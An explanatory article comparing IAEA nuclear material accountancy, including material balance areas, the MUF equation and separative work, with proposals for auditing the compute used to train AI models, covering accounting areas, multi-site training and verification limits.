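# Nuclear material accountancy as a model for auditing AI compute

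## Nuclear material accountancy and the proposal to apply it to AI compute

Nuclear material accountancy is the practice of keeping, reporting and checking records of how much nuclear material a plant holds, receives and ships. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspections on this practice. Inspectors compare the stock expected from a plant's records with the stock they can measure, and a gap between the two may mean that someone has taken uranium or plutonium for a weapon. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed a similar audit for the computing power, or compute, used for artificial intelligence. The operator of a large data centre would declare what its AI chips had done over some period, and an outside inspector would check that the declared work accounts for what the chips could have done. Nobody runs such an audit yet. Its inspectors would also face a problem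 that nuclear inspectors do not, because a finished computation leaves no material to measure.

### What the IAEA checks

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since March 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to safeguards, the inspections and measurements that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep their nuclear commitments. Each of these states concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. Since 1972 the agreements have followed one model text, which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

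Under the opening paragraph of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a state accepts safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in all its peaceful nuclear activities, solely to verify that none of it goes into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Source material is mostly natural uranium, and special fissionable material is mostly plutonium and enriched uranium.

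In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes how a state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and how agency inspectors then verify the report. The inspectors visit the declared plants, take measurements, check the layout of the buildings and keep parts of the plants under surveillance. The state gets its figures from each plant's operator, the company or public body that runs it.

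The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 field verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities, and conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. It no longer draws conclusions about states that keep an old exemption for small holdings, under which they do not have to admit inspectors.

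Nuclear accountancy counts material, though a weapon also takes designs, equipment and skilled people, because every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both have to be made in large, expensive plants. A kilogram of either is also in only one place at a time, whereas designs can travel as files and people can change employers. Deciding which materials to count still takes judgement. In 1999 the IAEA's Board of Governors considered two further elements, neptunium and americium. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the Board found the risk from neptunium considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, saw practically none from americium, and chose a lighter monitoring scheme.

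The glossary lists three objectives for the agency in a state with a comprehensive agreement: detecting the diversion of declared material from declared sites, the undeclared production or processing of material at those sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. Accountancy is most useful for detecting diversion. It is much less useful for finding an undeclared plant, because the agency has no accounts from that plant to check.

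Baker found that the early system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. In March 1995 the Board restated the goal of safeguards as verifying the "correctness and completeness" of states' declarations (quoted in IAEA 2013). A declaration is correct if what the state declared is accurate, and complete if the state declared everything. Two years later the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for additional agreements that give the agency wider legal authority.

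The IAEA offers "credible assurances" rather than certainty, and hopes the risk of early detection will deter states from diverting nuclear material. INFCIRC/153 has a narrower technical objective, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Like the IAEA, an auditor of AI compute would need numerical definitions of "timely" and "significant".

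### Chips, training runs and FLOP

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts those weights until the model performs well on its training data, and one complete training process is called a training run. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Developers do both on AI chips, which are processors that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks and exchange data with one another at high speed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives Google's TPUs and Nvidia's A100 and H100 as examples, and distinguishes them from gaming graphics cards, whose links to other chips are slower.

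The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed: operations per second.) A run's total comes from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of that peak achieved

An H100 can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. With 100,000 chips it would take about three days.

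Regulators have used totals of this kind as thresholds, with extra duties for developers whose training runs exceed a certain number of FLOP. The threshold is a proxy for how dangerous the resulting model will be, which nobody can measure well in advance. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour thresholds because FLOP are objective and because a regulator can act on them before a dangerous capability appears. They want a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, and one of them works with the campaign group PauseAI. They concede that any fixed number becomes outdated, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The EU's AI Act deals with this by allowing the European Commission to revise its thresholds without going back to the full Parliament.

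Regulators also rely on developers to report the compute that a threshold applies to. Suppose that a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP but reports 9 × 10^24. The reported figure falls below a threshold of 10^25, and nothing in the report would reveal the discrepancy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* covers recent rules in the EU, the United States and China and concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. An inspector who knew how many chips the company had and how long they ran could at least check whether 9 × 10^24 FLOP was plausible.

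### How the proposal took shape

Shavit, then at Harvard, explicitly compared auditing AI compute to nuclear safeguards. The types of centrifuge that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator runs them for longer and in a different configuration. Similarly, harmful and useful models can be trained on the same hardware, with training runs that differ at most in their code and data. Finding a data centre is therefore little help in determining whether it is training a harmful model. Shavit proposed that chips keep occasional records of their own activity, that inspectors check those records against the developer's account of its training runs, and that governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build a hidden stock and understate the total.

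The comparison between AI chips and centrifuges works well for dual use but less well for evidence. Enriched uranium stays in its cylinder until someone moves it, but a developer can delete a model's weights or copy them without a trace, so the chip has to keep a record while it works.

Shavit acknowledged gaps in his scheme. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in buyers' hands in 2023, many without the security features the scheme requires, and governments might not be able to find them. Those chips limit how small a training run the scheme could detect. The scheme does not cover small training runs at all, or what people do with a dangerous model once copies are in circulation.

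Baker, working at Stanford in the same year, asked whether the record of nuclear arms control gives grounds for optimism, and his answer was a qualified yes. The strongest system in each of three fields (non-proliferation, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests) has no known major failure. This is limited evidence, because by his count each system faced at most a few known attempts at a serious violation. For AI he looked only at training on large numbers of specialised chips, and concluded that enough preparation would reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. That preparation is substantial, requiring both methods of inspecting chips that protect secrets at an acceptable cost and an incomplete first system that governments could strengthen quickly once they wanted to. His rough calculations put the direct cost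 of inspections at or below what states already accept for non-proliferation. He also expected states to tolerate less expense and intrusion for AI, which was then a fairly low priority for them.

The term "AI compute accounting" comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not gone through peer review. They start from the reason that governments and laboratories have to discuss verification in 2026: a state that holds back on AI while a rival presses ahead puts itself at a disadvantage, so neither will hold back unless each can check on the other. They took a framework of the IAEA's and modified it. Owners and users of large AI clusters would declare what they have and what they did with it, and a verifier would then need to establish four things:

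- the declared computations took place as described;
- those computations complied with the rules;
- the declared clusters did no large undeclared work;
- there are no large undeclared clusters.

If all four hold, every large use of compute was compliant. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

The parallel with the IAEA's objectives is close in places. Looking for hidden clusters corresponds to looking for undeclared nuclear material across a whole state, and looking for undeclared work on a known cluster corresponds to monitoring a declared plant for diversion or secret production. The parallel does not extend to rules on content. Plutonium passes an accountancy check if it is where the records place it, but a training run can match its declaration exactly and still break a rule, for example because its data included prohibited biological sequences.

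Baker and colleagues add that the system is about as strong as its weakest check, since a cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of discovery. If three checks would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth only 20%, the overall chance of detection is close to 20%. A cheat could also spread a violation over several routes and stay below the threshold on each, so they suggest setting each check's threshold lower than the overall one.

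Why make compute the thing to count? Electricity goes into AI as well, and so do data, algorithms and people. Their argument is about intrusion. A resource with few other uses lets an inspector ignore unrelated activity, and a resource that takes up a lot of space is hard to hide. These are their ratings:

| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (high-end AI chips) | Relatively | Relatively large |
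| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Only chips do well on both counts. A training algorithm fits on a pocket-sized drive, and an audit of electricity would have to include every other customer on the grid. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but it is hard to see another resource rating higher. The same researchers would still use power meters inside data centres to estimate how much work the chips had done.

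The UN Scientific Advisory Board also chose compute, for somewhat different reasons. Frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Governments can detect compute, measure it and deny people access to it. Its supply is also concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The Board was much less sure about verification technology. Experts' estimates for building verification mechanisms into the hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

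### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

Many specialists dislike the nuclear comparison. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have called non-proliferation the wrong framework for AI governance. Ian Stewart, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, doubted that the IAEA was the best model for regulating AI. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, writing for Chatham House, said that the nuclear governance model would not work. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) finds that critics who reject the idea usually cite differences in the technology, in enforceability or in the role of states.

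Each of these points has merit. The technology differs because models and code can be copied and uranium cannot. The IAEA mostly reports violations and leaves enforcement to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, so an AI agency built the same way would depend on agreement among the great powers. The role of states may be the most difficult of the three. Private companies build the leading AI models. The United States and China matter most for AI, so an agreement would have to place its strictest obligations on them, but both are nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty does not oblige to accept safeguards. They accept safeguards voluntarily, and the IAEA draws conclusions only about "selected facilities" there.

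Krawec replies by asking which of the agency's tools could work without an "IAEA for AI", a proposal on which she takes no position. She assessed 24 tools for technical, institutional and political feasibility and for how soon they could be used, and she describes three at length. A public database of open-source information about AI, modelled on one that IAEA analysts use, rates high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers beyond what the law requires rates in the middle; the system cards that laboratories publish with new models are already a step towards it. A hardware inventory report for data centres rates low because someone would need the power to demand it. It would be modelled on the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all the nuclear material in a plant.

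The reply holds for some tools but not others, and it is weakest for accountancy, the tool on which the proposal depends. An inspector cannot check a company's accounts if the company is free to withhold them, so accountancy is one of the tools that need an institution, or at least a contract or a law, to require access.

That institution does not have to be complete from the start. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors before they spread to every nuclear facility in a state. The voluntary agreements of the nuclear-weapon states are another precedent, since a government or a laboratory could submit a single data centre to audit without waiting for a treaty. But these agreements allow states to withdraw material, so the IAEA certifies only that safeguarded material in the five countries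 either stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements".

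## Accounting areas and the material balance

Before an inspector can compare a plant's records with its stock, the operator and the inspector have to agree on which stock the records cover. A fuel factory may hold uranium as gas in cylinders, powder in drums, pellets on trays and finished rods in racks. If the factory kept one total for all of it and the total was wrong, nobody would know where to look for the error. Operators therefore divide a plant into areas and balance each one separately. An audit of AI compute would also need to define its areas, which could range from a single server to a whole company.

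### Dividing a plant and closing its balance

The accounting areas of a nuclear plant are called material balance areas (MBAs). Under INFCIRC/153, an area qualifies if it is possible to determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer into or out of it and, when necessary, its physical inventory, meaning the stock inside. An MBA does not need walls, and it can cover one workshop or, in what the IAEA calls a catch-all area, many small users of nuclear material across a state.

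The state sends the IAEA a description of each plant, including its layout and the form, quantity and location of its nuclear material. The IAEA uses this description to determine the plant's accounting areas, which then go into a Facility Attachment, a document the state and the IAEA agree on for that plant. Under the IAEA's standard reporting rules, the state reports separately for each area.

Paragraph 46(b) of INFCIRC/153 gives the agency four criteria for drawing the areas:

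- The size of an area should depend on how accurately the agency can balance it.
- The agency should use containment (walls, closed pipes, seals) and surveillance (mainly cameras) to help ensure that it measures every flow, so that it can concentrate its measurements at a few points.
- The agency may combine several areas into one, even at different sites, if this is consistent with its verification requirements.
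- If the state asks, the agency may draw a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information.

Measurement accuracy affects how large an accounting area should be, because errors grow with the quantity of material that passes through. With an error of 1 per cent, an area that handles 100 kg of plutonium a year has an uncertainty of 1 kg, and one that handles a tonne has an uncertainty of 10 kg, which is enough for a bomb. Smaller areas also narrow the search after a loss. But every new boundary needs instruments, and staff have to measure whatever crosses it.

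Reactor cores are an example of containment. Some reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings, so the core is closed when the yearly inventory is due. Inspectors then check the records of the fuel that went in and rely on the seal that has been in place since their previous verification. They examine and measure the fuel when the core next opens.

The special area works because nuclear material does not vanish. Inspectors can measure what enters a secret process and what leaves it, and the difference must still be inside. But the operator of a centrifuge plant, which raises the share of uranium-235 in its uranium, could still use the closed halls to enrich the uranium further than declared. The IAEA therefore has a right to enter the halls a limited number of times at short notice, under arrangements that protect the technology.

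Each area has key measurement points, where material takes a form that people can measure. They include the area's inputs, outputs, waste and stores. Operators calculate some entries in the accounts rather than measure them. A running reactor, for example, turns part of its uranium into plutonium inside sealed fuel rods, where nobody can weigh it, so the operator estimates the amount from the heat the reactor has produced.

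From then on the operator records every change in the area's stock. Increases include imports, receipts from other areas and plutonium made in a reactor. Decreases include exports, shipments, accidental losses, waste that staff have measured and discarded, and material that has turned into other elements. Each material is recorded in fixed units. Plutonium, for example, is recorded in grams, and enriched uranium in both total grams and grams of fissile isotopes. The book inventory is the last measured stock plus the increases and minus the decreases since then.

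About once a year the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring or estimating every batch on hand, and IAEA inspectors verify the result at the same time or soon afterwards. The interval between two such inventories is a material balance period, and the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. The operator can now close the balance, which means calculating the material unaccounted for (MUF):

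MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The book inventory is PB + X − Y, so MUF is the book inventory minus the ending physical inventory.

For example, an area where workers press powder containing plutonium into fuel pellets might begin the year with 120 kg of plutonium and receive 300 kg. It ships 308 kg in pellets and discards 2 kg in waste, so Y is 310 kg. The book inventory is therefore 120 + 300 − 310 = 110 kg. Staff find 109.2 kg in the physical inventory, so MUF is 0.8 kg. MUF would be negative if they found more than 110 kg.

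The equation is only useful if people measure each term separately. If the operator had entered whatever was left over as waste instead of measuring the waste, the waste figure would have been 2.8 kg and MUF would have been zero, regardless of what had happened to the other 0.8 kg.

### Item facilities and bulk facilities

In an item facility, all nuclear material stays in countable objects that nobody opens or alters. Most reactors and stores for reactor fuel are item facilities. The fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of sealed rods. Staff count the assemblies, check their identification and integrity, and carry forward the recorded content of each one. The same figure therefore appears on both sides of the balance and cancels out. If the books list 200 assemblies and staff find those 200, MUF is exactly zero. If they find 199, someone has to find out whether an entry is wrong or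 an assembly is missing.

Bulk facilities handle powders, liquids and gases. They include plants that convert or enrich uranium, plants that make fuel, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. Their accounts depend on scales, samples and laboratory analyses, all of which have some error. Material also settles in pipes, filters and ducts, where staff can only estimate the amount. MUF in a bulk facility should therefore be slightly above or below zero, and a long run of exact zeros would suggest that someone had adjusted the figures to balance. Whether an MUF of 0.8 kg is worrying depends on σMUF, the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce.

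Many plants handle both bulk material and countable items. A fuel factory can put its powder processing in one area and its finished assemblies in another, so that errors in weighing powder do not affect the count of assemblies. AI data centres have a similar mix, since an auditor can count the chips but has to estimate from meters and logs how much computing they did.

### Ways of hiding a loss

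The IAEA's glossary lists the main ways in which an operator could conceal a removal. They are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose that the operator of the pellet area secretly takes 2 kg of plutonium, so that the closing stock is really 107.2 kg instead of 109.2 kg. PB remains 120 kg, and the other figures in the accounts depend on the method:

| What the operator does | X (kg) | Y (kg) | Declared PE (kg) | Declared MUF (kg) | What could expose it |
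|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps true records and blames measurement error | 300 | 310 | 107.2 | 2.8 | Comparing MUF with the expected error |
| Overstates the closing stock | 300 | 310 | 109.2 | 0.8 | Measuring the containers |
| Overstates the waste | 300 | 312 | 107.2 | 0.8 | Measuring the waste |
| Understates receipts | 298 | 310 | 107.2 | 0.8 | Comparing the sender's records |
| Borrows 2 kg from another plant for the inspection | 300 | 310 | 109.2 | 0.8 | Inspecting both plants at once |
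| Puts dummy material in place of the plutonium | 300 | 310 | 109.2 | 0.8 | Testing the contents |

Only the operator who diverts material but keeps true records has a larger MUF. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" and warns that the chance of detecting it is low where measurements are poor or where a plant handles very large quantities. Every other method leaves MUF at 0.8 kg, so an inspector who checked only MUF would miss them all.

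Inspectors therefore also take their own measurements and use them to recalculate the balance. In the case of the overstated closing stock, if they measured every container, their estimate of MUF would be 2.8 kg. In practice they measure a random sample and extrapolate. For any category of material they have not measured, they use the operator's figure, so an overstated waste figure can go undetected if nobody measures the waste. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" because an operator could adjust them until MUF looked harmless.

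Transfers between areas give an inspector two records of the same material. In the glossary's example, the shipper's figure for a drum is 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg. Measurement error can cause such a difference, and an operator could use that as cover for removing material. The agency therefore tests these differences statistically and also adds them up over several periods, since a small difference that always runs in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance.

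Inspectors guard against borrowing by visiting plants simultaneously or within a short time of each other, so that the same plutonium cannot be counted at two of them. In fuel factories the IAEA can instead use short-notice random inspections. The operator submits operating data to a "mailbox" almost as events happen, and inspectors arrive on unpredictable dates to check the data against what is in the plant. The operator therefore has to commit to the figures before knowing when inspectors will come.

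The main worry in an item facility is that an operator will replace a fuel assembly with a dummy, which keeps the count correct. Inspectors therefore have to test the radiation from some assemblies as well as count them. A more careful operator would remove a little material from each of many containers, and inspectors need more precise measurements to detect this than to detect an empty container.

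### Drawing the boundary around AI chips

In a data centre, chips perform the computation in place, and only information crosses the boundary. X and Y therefore have no direct counterparts, and an auditor would have to balance chip-time instead, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they spend in an area. The auditor would still need an accounting area to decide which chips and which declared work belong in the same account, and where to put the instruments.

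Training produces several kinds of traffic. Data and programs go to the chips. Each chip or group of chips calculates gradients, which are lists of proposed adjustments to the model's weights, and the chips exchange these so that they all apply the same adjustment. From time to time the developer saves a copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint. How much of this traffic crosses the boundary depends on the size of the area:

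| Accounting area | Main flows across its boundary |
|---|---|
| Server, often with eight AI chips | Data and programs; gradients and intermediate results passing to and from other servers; parts of the weights |
| Networked cluster | Data and programs coming in; checkpoints and finished weights going out; users' requests and the answers |
| Data centre | The same flows for every cluster and customer in the building, plus gradients if a training run also uses other sites |
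| Company | Outside data, released weights, users' requests and the answers, traffic with rented data centres |

The table omits the single chip because, according to Baker and colleagues, its links to memory and neighbouring chips would be very difficult to tap. These links are proprietary and carry terabytes per second, and the manufacturer packages the memory together with the chip. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second, follow more open specifications and use parts that engineers can replace more easily. The containment criterion therefore favours keeping the fastest links inside the boundary and measuring the slower ones, although a tap outside the server reveals less about what the chips are doing.

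Even the slower links produce too much traffic to keep. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to sample the traffic or analyse it on the spot. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers of eight chips, so an auditor who treated each server as an area would have 12,500 accounts to close. Most would give the auditor little information on their own. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists several signs of frontier-scale training, including the number of chips involved, steady use near peak speed, and particular patterns of communication within a server. An auditor can find the number of chips involved only by combining the servers' records.

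If the accounting area is a networked cluster, a whole training run usually falls into one account and its gradients stay inside the area, so the auditor can concentrate on the links to storage and the outside world. The drawback, as with large areas in nuclear plants, is that the same percentage of unexplained activity amounts to more in a larger area. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. If an audit left 1 per cent of chip-time unexplained over 90 days, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP could go undetected in a cluster of 10,000 such chips, and ten times as much in a cluster of 100,000.

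Splitting the larger cluster into ten accounts would make the gap harder to use, because the operator would have to spread the hidden work over ten groups of chips, and training works best on chips with fast links to one another. Separate accounts would also let the auditor see which group had the unexplained time. The gap would remain, however, because the operator could still hide 1 per cent in each account.

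A data centre has the clearest physical boundary, with a fence, a limited number of doors and a connection to the grid. A few standard meters might be enough to measure its total electricity supply. But that total includes cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, so an auditor would have to estimate their consumption and subtract it to find out what the AI chips used. Baker and colleagues expect finer metering to give smaller errors but require more equipment. They consider a meter on the power unit that feeds each server a workable compromise, whereas metering individual chips might mean redesigning the server. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, much as nuclear inspectors look for undeclared pipes.

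*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting at the level of the data centre. The method assumes that the auditor knows about every chip in the building, but a data centre can house several clusters, and one of them could be missing from the declaration.

Legally, the company is the natural accounting area, because it decides what to train and would be responsible for breaking the rules. A company-wide account also keeps a training run in one account when it uses several buildings. But the boundary is harder to inspect, because the company may rent chips in data centres that belong to others, and the account covers only the sites the company lists.

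Baker and colleagues' definition of a large cluster partly joins these two levels, because it counts the chips that one entity controls even if they are spread over many places. That definition suits the rules they have in mind, but an inspector still has to visit buildings one at a time. A nested arrangement would probably work best, with meters on servers, an account for each physical cluster and a combined account for each company. INFCIRC/153 offers a nuclear precedent for the company account, since it allows areas at distinct sites to form a single account.

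### Secret processes in a closed area

AI companies would almost certainly ask for a special accounting area around sensitive steps, because their weights, data and training methods are worth far more to a competitor than the layout of a building. It would be convenient if an auditor could inspect only what enters and leaves the sensitive computation.

The boundary gives an auditor much less assurance than in a nuclear plant, because what leaves a computation need not match what entered it. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless output. Training data might never cross the boundary, because chips inside can generate it. A training cluster is like a centrifuge hall in this way, where the quantity of uranium can be correct while the operator enriches it too far. An auditor therefore needs some information from inside the area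 to know what kind of work took place.

Baker and colleagues propose secure computers that both parties can examine. The company enters its confidential records, an agreed program checks them, and the computer outputs only a very short result, such as a pass or a fail. The auditor learns whether the work complied, while the company's weights stay where they are. This moves the sensitive boundary from the training cluster to a much smaller machine, which both parties would have to trust. The technology to do this at scale is still under development.

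### One training run at several sites

A developer can train one model on chips at several sites. Each site processes its own share of the data, and the sites exchange gradients to keep their copies of the model identical. In Section 1's example, 10,000 H100s took about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the developer placed 5,000 of those chips at each of two sites, and the link between them caused no delay, each site would perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. Neither site's account would reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the training run as a whole would.

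An auditor would therefore want to treat the exchange of gradients like a transfer between material balance areas. Each site would log the time and size of every exchange, along with a hash, a short string calculated from the data that changes if the data changes. The auditor would compare the logs from both ends. The traffic could be easy to notice. A full set of gradients contains one number for each weight, so at two bytes per number, a model with a trillion weights produces 2 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabytes per second needs 20 seconds to send that, and 50,000 exchanges would add up to 100 petabytes in each direction. Developers could make the traffic smaller and less noticeable by compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often.

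Matching transfer records would be more exact for files than for uranium. Two scales can give different weights for the same drum, but a file either arrives intact or does not, so the expected difference is zero, as it is for nuclear material counted as discrete items. A mismatch in the logs would mean a technical fault or a false entry.

A transfer that neither site records is the harder case. If one nuclear area sends 2 kg of plutonium to another and both leave it out of their books, MUF rises by 2 kg in the first area and falls by 2 kg in the second. An unrecorded transfer of gradients doesn't show up in either account, because the sender keeps its copy and no quantity at either site changes. Each site could declare that it had trained a separate, smaller model, and both chip-time accounts would balance. The auditor would need an independent instrument on the link between the sites, or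 some way of checking that the two smaller training runs had taken place.

Borrowing also has a counterpart in compute accounting. If a company trains a model at one site and lists the same training run in the accounts of a second, the chips at the second site are free for undeclared work. Each account looks complete if the auditor reads it alone. As with simultaneous inspections, the remedy is to close the accounts of all sites for the same period and compare their contents. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for duplicate or nearly duplicate submissions for a similar purpose. Some repetition is legitimate, so the auditor would need a rule for how much to allow.

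Accounts from different sites can only be added together if they use the same unit. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run that its operator declares as 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If one site reported the operations that the model required and another reported everything its chips did, their total would measure neither. INFCIRC/153 prescribes the units for nuclear material, and an AI agreement would have to do the same for compute.

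Rented chips may offer the best opportunity for matching records. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so the provider has a record of what it sold and the customer has a record of what it bought. Their interests are opposed, since the provider wants payment for every hour and the customer does not want to pay for hours it never received. A company that trains on its own sites lacks this check because it keeps both sets of records.

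## Computation leaves no inventory, but chip-time can be balanced

The pellet area's balance worked because staff could measure 109.2 kg of plutonium at the end of the year. That closing physical inventory is the only term in the MUF equation that does not depend on records made while the material was moving. Computation leaves nothing comparable to measure afterward, so an account of FLOP has no equivalent term.

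### What the closing inventory adds

Suppose that in February a clerk records a 33 kg delivery as 30 kg. Workers press the powder into pellets and ship them, and by summer nobody can weigh that delivery again. The books show receipts of 297 kg instead of 300 kg, which makes the book inventory at the end of the year 107 kg. Staff still find 109.2 kg, and MUF is −2.2 kg. An area cannot hold more plutonium than it started with and received, so staff know that some entry is wrong and can look for it. Without the closing inventory, the mistake could stay in the books permanently.

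Anyone who doubts the 109.2 kg can also have it measured again. An inspector can reweigh the drum on different scales or send a sample to another laboratory, and a seal on the drum preserves the result until the next visit. An error in measuring the closing stock will affect next year's balance, giving staff another chance to notice it.

In an account of FLOP, both stocks would be empty. A chip performs an operation and uses it up in the same instant, so whatever the operator counts as produced (X) also counts as consumed (Y), and nothing is on hand at the beginning or the end:

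MUF = 0 + X − X − 0 = 0

The equation gives zero whether the cluster spent the quarter on an approved model, a forbidden one or nothing at all.

Plutonium is conserved, apart from slow radioactive decay and whatever a reactor burns, so a kilogram that entered an area is either still there or has left. A chip's operations leave no such stock to measure, because their results stay in memory only briefly before later results overwrite them. An operator cannot save up capacity either, since a chip left idle on Monday cannot do two days' work on Tuesday.

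Nuclear plants also perform services that can't be weighed, and inspectors have found ways to work out afterwards how much of a service a plant performed. Two of these services are similar enough to computing to be worth testing as analogies.

### Separative work

An enrichment plant separates natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235 by weight, into a product with a higher share of uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with a lower share. Customers pay for the effort of separation, measured in separative work units (SWU). Separative work, like a FLOP, is not a substance. If a centrifuge stands idle for a day, that day's capacity is lost, as it is with an idle chip.

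The difference is that anyone who knows the masses and enrichments of the three streams can recalculate the work. If F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and xF, xP and xT their shares of uranium-235, then conservation of uranium gives two equations:

F = P + T

xF·F = xP·P + xT·T

The separative work follows from a value function, V, which assigns a value per kilogram to uranium at each enrichment:

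V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

separative work = P·V(xP) + T·V(xT) − F·V(xF)

As an example, Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, points out that 1,000 kg of tails containing 0.2 per cent uranium-235 could be left over from about 220 kg of reactor fuel at 3 per cent or from about 5.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium at 93 per cent. The equations give the rest:

| | Reactor fuel (3%) | Weapon-grade uranium (93%) |
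|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1,223 kg | 1,006 kg |
| Product | 223 kg | 5.5 kg |
| Tails (0.2%) | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Separative work | 961 SWU | 1,304 SWU |

Fetter considers an operator who made the weapon-grade uranium and wants to hide it. The operator could record an amount of reactor fuel that would have used the same feed and separative work, so that uranium purchases and the plant's running hours both look right. For fuel at 3 per cent, the operator would have to record about 213 kg of fuel and 790 kg of tails at 0.095 per cent. But the plant's yard holds 1,000 kg of tails at 0.2 per cent and the fuel does not exist, so the false records account for the separative work but do not match the uranium on site.

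The tails also contain evidence of how highly the plant enriched its product. Natural uranium includes a little uranium-234, which the plant separates even more strongly than uranium-235. Reaching a high enrichment takes a longer chain of machines, which leaves less uranium-234 in the tails. Fetter calculates that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails is 10 to 12 per cent higher after weapon-grade production than after reactor-fuel production, a difference that a mass spectrometer can detect easily.

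Inspectors need to know something about the ore to interpret this evidence, because the share of uranium-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent, about as much as the effect itself. Sharp's *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants* finds that inspectors can still tell low from high enrichment without knowing the feed, but that the mass of the product is harder to estimate. An operator could also hide the incriminating tails, though this would be hard for a large programme. Fetter estimated that concealing 10 per cent of American production of highly enriched uranium would have meant hiding 100,000 tons of depleted uranium.

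The recalculated figure is a minimum because a plant that mixes streams of unequal enrichment wastes some of its separative work, and measuring the final masses does not show how much. So an inspector who compares the plant's capacity with the recalculated work will find a gap that may come from idle machines, poor operation or hidden enrichment.

### Plutonium, power records and old graphite

Plutonium forms when uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons. Fetter estimates that a production reactor yields about one gram for every megawatt-day of heat, so one that ran at 25 megawatts for 300 days should have made about 7.5 kg. That estimate depends on the accuracy of the power records, which the operator writes. Someone who knew the plant well could invent an operating history in which the reactor reached its present state without ever being refueled, and then hide the fuel that had actually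 been removed and the plutonium from it.

Fetter's answer was to look for evidence in parts of the reactor that stay in place for its whole life. He called the search for such evidence nuclear archaeology. Many production reactors have a large core of graphite, which slows the neutrons down. The graphite contains traces of other elements, and passing neutrons turn some of their atoms into rare radioactive ones. Calcium-40 becomes calcium-41, for example, and nickel-58 becomes nickel-59. Both products decay so slowly, with half-lives of 103,000 and 75,000 years, that almost everything the reactor ever made is still there. As long as only a small part of the original element has changed,

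calcium-41 atoms / calcium-40 atoms ≈ σ × Φ

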